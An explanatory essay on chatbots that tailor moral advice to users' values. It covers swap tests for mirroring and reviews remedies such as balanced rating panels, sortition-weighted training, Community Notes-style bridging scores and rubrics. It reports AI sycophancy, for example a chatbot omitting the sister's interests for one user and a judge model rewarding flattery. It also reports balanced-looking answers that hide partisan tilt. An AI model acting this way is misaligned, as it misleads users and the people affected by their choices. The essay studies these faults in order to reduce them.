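The first objection to adapting to the user is that it can make a model's advice inconsistent. If a chatbot tells a teenager that their mother was wrong to go out and tells the mother that she wasn't, at least one of them has bad advice, and both may return to the quarrel more confident. Even a consistent verdict can mislead if each user hears only the reasons they already accept. A brother who hears only about duty may never learn why his sister thinks their arrangement is unfair.

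Adaptation can also become manipulation. Suppose a chatbot recommends staying with the father because he is lonely but, to be more persuasive, tells a religious user that staying is a sacred duty. The chatbot is exploiting the user's values if it has only added the word "sacred" to advice that rests on something else, but not if duty really does support staying, because then it has given a reason the user can share.

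One practical test is to swap the clues about the user's identity, keep the situation fixed, and check whether the verdict, the relevant facts and the strongest counterargument stay the same. The moral vocabulary can differ.

In the promotion example, suppose one user mentions church and another mentions the sister's burnout. The chatbot advises both to stay and warns both that the chance may not come again. It talks to the first about duty and to the second about loneliness and fairness. Swapping the clues would change only the wording, so this adaptation is not a fault.

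Now suppose both users have decided to go, and ask whether they can sign the contract before telling the sister, who would then have four weeks to arrange care. The chatbot tells the churchgoer that this would be a betrayal, because four weeks isn't enough. It tells the other user, who has said that people should live their own lives, that adults don't need their siblings' permission to change jobs, and it doesn't mention the four weeks. The sister is in the same position both times, but the chatbot considers her interests only when the churchgoer asks.

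| After swapping the clues | Should I stay? | Can I sign before telling my sister? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Same | Reversed |
| Relevant facts | Same | One user no longer hears about the four weeks |
| Strongest counterargument | Both hear that the chance may not return | Only one hears the sister's side |
| Moral vocabulary | Changes | Changes |
| Result | Acceptable | A fault |

A chatbot can be right to give different users different verdicts. If someone asks which choice they would regret less, their values are part of the evidence, so the answer should vary from person to person. What they owe the sister doesn't depend on their values in the same way. Someone who thinks morality is relative to a person's own commitments would dispute this, but could still want the chatbot to mention the four weeks.

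The promotion question concerns both the user's own life and what the user owes to others, so it falls between these cases. A chatbot can state openly how its answer depends on the user's values, for instance by saying that staying makes more sense for someone who puts family before career. Both users can then receive the same answer and see how their values affect it.

The test also has to allow for chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Klem and Peters found that in the consumer apps, about 9% of pairs did not get the same result in all three attempts. If verdicts changed in 12% of cases after a swap of the user's identity and in 5% after a repeat of the same prompt, only about 7 percentage points would reflect the user's identity. Refusals need counting too, since a chatbot that gives one group a verdict and another an overview of both sides is treating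 them differently.

The test misses some faults. A model passes if it refuses everyone or gives everyone the same slanted verdict. A model can also keep a counterargument but cut it to half a sentence. Restating the counterargument in the user's own moral terms could weaken it too, since the sister's complaint about fairness may not mean the same thing once the chatbot has rewritten it as a point about family loyalty. Raters who don't share the user's outlook could check whether the other side's case is still recognisable.

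### Effects on users' own judgement

Mirroring matters more because chatbots can influence what people think. Timoneda cites experiments in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and others in which they changed people's policy attitudes and candidate preferences. The finding closest to a change in moral judgement still comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, whose participants became less willing to make amends after receiving approval.

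A chatbot can lean towards a user's view and still be more moderate than the user, so mirroring doesn't necessarily push people apart. For example, two users' views on abortion might be at 1 and 9 on Timoneda's scale, and a conversation might move each of them a tenth of the way towards the chatbot's answer. If each answer is more moderate than the user's view, the two users end up less than 8 points apart.

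| What the chatbot tells the two users | Gap between them afterwards |
|---|---|
| The same answer to both | 7.2 |
| 4.8 and 8.4 (GPT-5.5's range) | 7.6 |
| 0.1 and 8.2 (DeepSeek's range, when it answered) | 8.0 |

In this example, the mirrored answers do not noticeably widen the gap, but they remove some or all of the convergence that a shared answer would have produced. Convergence isn't always good, because a slanted shared answer moves everyone in the direction of the slant.

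The assumption of equal influence may also make mirroring look better than it is. If people trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them, answers that repeat their views could have more effect than answers that challenge them. Rathje and colleagues found that agreeing chatbots made attitudes more extreme. This simple calculation can reproduce that result only if the chatbot's answer is more extreme than the user's view.

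An experiment on moral vocabulary would randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues from care, one that argues from loyalty, or one that mirrors them, with all three giving the same advice. Researchers would measure people's judgements of new dilemmas before the conversations and some weeks later. They should also ask people to explain the other side's position, because a mirroring chatbot might leave someone's verdicts unchanged while making them worse at understanding anyone who disagrees.

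## Would mixed political rating panels or other changes fix it?

Mixed panels would probably reduce a model's overall political tilt, but they would stop only part of the mirroring, because they can't cancel out a habit that raters on both sides share, such as favoring answers that side with the user. Some other changes target mirroring more directly, though researchers have mostly tested them on political opinions rather than moral vocabulary.

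### Answers that both sides approve of

A politically mixed panel is useful only if its members can agree on which answers are good. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* tested whether Americans can do this on 20 policy issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers.

The researchers define neutrality by how people react to an answer. They first rule out any answer if another one would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier, $\mathcal{P}$. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier where the two sides' approval scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are closest:

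$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \,|s_1(y) - s_2(y)|.$$

Without the first step, an answer that everyone hated equally would count as neutral.

For each issue, the researchers took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. Five AI models answered each question in their default style. GPT-5.4 wrote three more answers, one arguing for the policy, one against it, and one with a short paragraph for each side. The 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. The scores below run from 0 (strongly disagree with "I approve of this AI response") to 1 (strongly agree).

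| Answer | Approval, conservative side of the issue | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues on which it was the most neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
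| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |

On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech, the best answers reached 0.70 with both. On this scale, 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so both sides approved of these answers, but not enthusiastically.

The default answers mostly leaned liberal, but on vouchers and hate speech, most models did better with the conservative side. Grok was almost perfectly balanced on average, but its answers swung towards the liberal side on abortion and the conservative side on deportation. Its answers were on the Pareto frontier for only 5% of issues, so another answer nearly always pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

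On average, people scored an answer that gave both sides only about 0.06 lower than one that argued only for their own. They scored an answer that argued only for the other side a further 0.21 lower. If half the raters are on each side, the two-sided answer therefore averages 0.685, compared with 0.61 for either one-sided answer. It would stay ahead of all the others until about 73% of raters were on the liberal side, when GPT's default would overtake it. So a panel may not need to be perfectly balanced, as long as the answers it compares include a good two-sided one.

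When people rate only answers written for their own side, the advantage disappears, because 0.75 beats 0.69. Author-coupled labelling comes close to that situation.

The losses on some issues were larger than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives rated the two-sided answer 26% lower than one that took their side, and on police funding, liberals rated it 14% lower. The wording of the question also mattered. Agreement that an answer was "fair" fell by 2% or less when it gave both sides, so developers who ask raters about fairness may get less partisan feedback than those who ask which answer they like.

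Approval was significantly lower when the question was politically or emotionally charged, especially for the models' default answers, so testing a remedy only on neutral survey questions isn't enough. The drop could also be a sign of mirroring, if models follow the question's slant and annoy everyone who doesn't share it. The published regression can't test this because it includes how charged a question was but not in which direction. The dataset records the direction, so researchers could check.

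The participants' comments give limited evidence about moral vocabulary. Among well-liked answers, 31% of comments on the one-sided ones praised arguments about fairness or individual rights, compared with 12% for the two-sided ones. But the one-sided answers may have contained more of these arguments. The study also collected ratings only of finished answers and did not train a model on the ratings.

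### Choosing raters by lottery

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained models on a more representative set of ratings. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies. The team applied it to the people who rated answers in PRISM.

They set targets based on the US adult population for seven traits: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could come within a tenth of every target had 145 people. Many panels of that size qualified, so the next step was a lottery among them. Their method, LEXIMIN, sets the odds so that the person least likely to be picked has the highest possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely person, and so on. People with identical traits get the same chance.

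The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' choices. For the Soft Panel, they kept everyone and weighted each person by their chance $\pi_i$ of being drawn. If $L_i$ is the average training loss on rater $i$'s comparisons and $k$ is the panel size, the Soft Panel minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i.$$

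Someone with a 30% chance of selection therefore counts three times as much as someone with a 10% chance. Averaged over all possible draws, the Hard Panel's loss equals this weighted loss.

GPT-5.2 compared the trained models by ranking their answers to 3,000 questions according to 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, the Soft Panel version beat the version trained on everyone's unweighted choices 52% of the time, and the Hard Panel version beat it 62%.

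The Soft Panel's 2-point gain is a better guide to the effect of representativeness than the Hard Panel's larger gain. The Soft Panel averages over every panel the lottery could produce, while the Hard Panel result comes from a single draw that may have been lucky. Even the 2-point gain may have another source, because ordinary training gives more weight to raters who made more comparisons, and neither panel method does.

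The experiment tests a remedy for moral tilt only indirectly. The quotas did not include politics or moral foundations, although religion may partly stand in for them. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and nobody measured whether the model's moral vocabulary changed. Because PRISM participants rated answers to their own prompts, even a perfectly representative panel could train a model to mirror each user's moral views.

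### Rewarding what both sides accept

Bridging algorithms use everyone's ratings but reward only the approval that political viewpoint doesn't explain. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the system's original title, describes the method. It models rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

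$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $i_u$ is the rater's leniency, and $i_n$ is the note's quality. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, so it is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics. It labels a note helpful if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

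*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that when only one side likes a note, a large viewpoint term explains the ratings best. The quality term then stays small. The algorithm encourages this by penalising large quality and leniency terms five times as heavily as large viewpoint terms, under the settings given in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026).

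Suppose raters, 70% of them conservative, compare two answers about the ageing father. One argues from loyalty alone, and the other from both loyalty and care. For simplicity, set the overall mean at 0.5 and leniency at zero, code viewpoint as +1 for conservatives and −1 for liberals, and ignore the penalties.

| | Loyalty answer | Answer using both |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives' rating | 1.0 | 0.7 |
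| Liberals' rating | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Plain average of all raters | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Viewpoint term, $f_n$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| Quality term, $i_n$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The loyalty answer has the higher plain average because most raters score it very highly. But it scores lower on the quality term, which here depends only on the midpoint between the two sides' ratings, regardless of how many people each side has. If a developer used these numbers as rewards, with $\beta = 5$ and a model that gave each answer half the time before training, the trained model would give the broader answer 43% of the time under the plain average and 62% under the quality term.

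The mix of raters still matters with bridging. The ratings alone can't determine the middle of the viewpoint scale, because moving the zero point changes the quality terms without changing any predicted rating. If zero were at the average rater, who leans conservative in this example, the loyalty answer would win again, with a quality term of 0.26. The penalty on raters' viewpoint terms pulls the zero point toward that average. A developer can avoid the problem by recruiting equal numbers of raters from both sides.

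Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using the quality term to train a language model to write notes. A reward model would predict how different types of people would rate a note, and the developer would calculate the quality term from those predictions. This would also help with chatbots, because bridging needs ratings from several people and often only one person rates an answer. The method depends on the disagreement between raters, so developers could not reduce the ratings to majority votes first.

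No published experiment appears to have trained a chatbot on a bridging score and then measured its moral vocabulary. In a related study, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters across the political spectrum judged notes written by language models more favourably than notes written by people. Centrists rated the models' notes helpful about 10 percentage points more often. So models can write text that both sides like, but the study doesn't show what training on a bridging score would do.

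The Habermas machine drafts statements of a group's common ground and uses predicted approval to choose which ones to show people. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), a language model writes 16 candidate statements, a separate model predicts how each group member would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner. The group then votes on four such winners. The paper argues that a system like this should also guarantee minorities some influence, instead of relying on the vote to turn out well.

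The third project, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), did change a model's training. It rewarded the model for covering the range of human views on a question, and the model outperformed an earlier system built for that purpose. But covering more views may not make an answer more widely accepted, because adding one group's view can make another group like the answer less.

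### Changing the comparison or the standard

Some remedies keep the same raters but change what they see or how developers use their judgements. The effects described below are predictions from the theory of how choices become rewards, and only some have experimental support.

| Remedy | Global tilt | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides judge the same answers | Reduces it | Removes self-agreement, but not a shared habit of siding with the asker |
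| Representative lottery or weights | Reduces it if the quotas track values | No effect if people still rate answers to their own prompts |
| Bridging score | Reduces it | Same limit as a mixed panel |
| Raters who did not write the prompt | No effect | Reduces it |
| Pairs that differ only in moral framing | Reduces it | Reduces it if the prompts contain clues about the user |
| Rubric for reasons | Reduces it if the judges are even-handed | Reduces it if the rubric compares answers to different users |
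| Written principles | Depends on who applies them | Depends on who applies them |

Using separate raters breaks the link between a user's values and the rater's own, though raters may still try to please the user. A developer could also hide clues such as a mention of church from the raters but leave them in the reward model's prompt. The raters' choices would then not teach the reward model to connect church with talk of duty. But raters would still need to see the clues that matter to the answer.

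Developers could mix framing-swap control pairs into ordinary rating work. The two answers in each pair, like the original two about the father, give the same advice and are equally well reasoned but use different moral terms. If a group of raters consistently preferred one set of terms, developers could measure how strong that preference was before training a model on their ratings.

Developers could also label these pairs as ties and train the reward model on them, though this might take many pairs. In the earlier mirroring example, users picked their own framing 65% of the time and the trained model supplied it 96% of the time. Adding one tied pair for every ordinary comparison of this kind would lower the reward model's learned preference to 57.5%, but the trained model would still supply the user's framing 82% of the time. With nine tied pairs for every ordinary one, the trained model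 would supply it 57% of the time. A fixed penalty on matching vocabulary would need less data, if developers could detect a match reliably.

The closest test of this idea used matched political topics. Phan, Kim and colleagues asked models to praise or criticise subjects that play similar roles on the left and right, such as Obama and Reagan (*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, 2026). They then trained Qwen3-14B using an AI judge that compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example. Answers midway between the two received the highest reward, but only if they were also helpful.

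On a test of whether matched topics get similar rhetorical treatment, Qwen's score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. Its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The final scoring used a different AI model from the training judge, which makes it less likely that Qwen had merely learned that judge's quirks.

These results concern tilt, and the users in the test did not reveal their own values. Matched topics such as Islam and Christianity also differ in more than framing. Phan and colleagues suggest adapting the method to sycophancy by pairing an example that flatters the user with one that contradicts them, but they did not test this. The midpoint between flattery and contradiction also might not be right.

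With a rubric, raters score specific qualities of each answer separately instead of making a single judgement about which answer is better. For the question about telling the sister, they might score whether the answer mentions that she would have four weeks to arrange care, whether it considers her interests, and whether its reasons support its verdict.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a rubric of 329 items from Anthropic's document describing how its Claude models should behave. In their experiments, language models scored answers on 89 of the items and also used the document to rank the answers. The researchers worked out how much weight each item carried in those rankings.

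For one of the three models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the document discourages sycophancy. Writing down the principle had not been enough to make the judge follow it. Because sycophancy had its own item, the researchers could see the mistake and change the weight. The judge scored this item by comparing the original answer with answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion. Models trained with a penalty on sycophancy became much less likely to rate a piece of writing higher because the user said they liked it. The penalty also worked on types of writing that were not in the training data.

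This is the most direct evidence for a remedy that targets mirroring. The same design could compare a chatbot's advice to someone who mentions going to church with its advice to someone who doesn't, and penalise differences in the verdict or the facts included.

A rubric can also limit what a reward model learns from biased choices. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference data to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed this bias on to the trained model, but rubric-based ones mostly did not, because the relevant item recorded whether men and women were treated differently, not which of them benefited. An item for moral mirroring could work the same way. However, the researchers also gave liberal and conservative arguments separate items and could make a model lean either way by changing the weights, so a developer could use a rubric to create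 a political tilt on purpose.

Giving a trained model written instructions seems even less effective. Phan and colleagues tried Anthropic's published instructions for even-handedness on Claude models. The answers became more consistent, but their helpfulness fell by about as much.

### Could balanced feedback make answers bland?

Any reward for broad approval risks producing bland answers. Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximise the bridging score would settle on a "safe, bland optimum". The climate-message experiment suggests the same risk, because people penalised moral language they didn't share more clearly than they rewarded their own.

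The approval study gives some reason for optimism. Its two-sided answers contained arguments, and participants still gave high overall ratings to 42% of them, compared with 37% of default answers and 34% of one-sided ones. But only 9% of comments on well-liked two-sided answers praised them for taking a reasoned position, compared with 20% for well-liked default answers. Someone choosing between a promotion and caring for their father may want advice rather than arguments for both sides.

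Phan and colleagues sensibly multiplied balance by helpfulness, so an evasive reply scores low however balanced it is. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research.

Balanced wording can also be superficial. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared a language model before and after alignment training, using 84 prompts. After training, the model tended to begin political answers by acknowledging complexity and then list perspectives, but the researchers still found partisan structure inside the model. A developer who checks only for balanced phrasing could miss a tilt that returns when a user presses for a verdict.

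### Would balancing left and right balance moral values?

The moral reframing experiments suggested that a politically balanced panel could still tilt a model towards care. Political balance is also a poor guide to how a panel divides on purity or proportionality.

A single political scale can miss other disagreements between raters, as Community Notes shows. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings and found a second dimension, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

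Some of the notes may have gone unpublished because they were worse, and adding the second dimension did not raise their quality terms. But it did show which raters supported them, information the one-dimensional model had lost. Similarly, the approval study found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty fit poorly on the main liberal-conservative scale.

Developers could give raters the MFQ-2 and set quotas for its six foundations. Quotas like those of Sana and colleagues apply to one trait at a time, so a panel wouldn't need every possible combination of values. More quotas would still make suitable panels harder to find, and the seven that Sana and colleagues used had already limited their panel to 145 of 1,394 people.

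Other countries need their own panels, because both the approval study and the consistency training used American political divisions. Smaller language communities may have too few raters. On Community Notes, 7.76% of notes in Greek were published, below the global rate of 10.85%. Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that the Greek rate would be 11.68% with an equal number of ratings per note, so the gap came from a shortage of raters rather than a bias against Greek notes in the publishing rule.

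### Is an answer that everyone likes a good one?

Broad approval doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Liberals and conservatives might both like an answer about the father that is warm and respectful but doesn't mention his wish to move into sheltered housing. Li and colleagues worry that a model trained for approval could learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* replies that each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, which should push answers towards the truth. This is plausible when the sides have opposing interests in a fact, but it gives less protection when neither side notices an error or when both would rather not hear something. The paper leaves this question for future work, and its study deliberately used disputes about values rather than facts.

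A rubric and a mixed panel could compensate for each other's weaknesses. Judges would first use the rubric to reject answers that omit important facts or ignore a strong objection, and the panel would then choose among the rest. The panel could no longer reward a bad argument for its moral vocabulary, though it could still favour one vocabulary among good arguments. The judges would also need to be tested with control pairs, since they might score familiar moral reasons as better reasons.

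### Who chooses the panel and the principles?

None of these methods can remove the developer's own choices, such as which traits get quotas, which positions count as a side, and how much weight a rubric gives to candour or kindness. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on training language models with human feedback, found that researchers often wrote the starter questions, ethical scenarios or principles themselves, and could influence raters through the guidelines they wrote.

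One partial answer is to let the public make more of these choices, as the Americans who voted on the 75 principles did. Another is to choose which sides an answer presents based on how opinion is distributed. Under a rule suggested in the approval study, any large enough group that shares a view gets a place. If an answer had room for four positions, a quarter of the population with similar views could claim one. Someone would still have to set the number of positions and decide how similar people's views must be to count as shared.

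Developers can at least let others check their choices. The Community Notes code and ratings are public, so anyone can rerun the algorithm and see which notes would appear under a different rule. If a company published its rater quotas, its rubric weights and an anonymised sample of its control pairs, outsiders could run the same kind of check on a chatbot.
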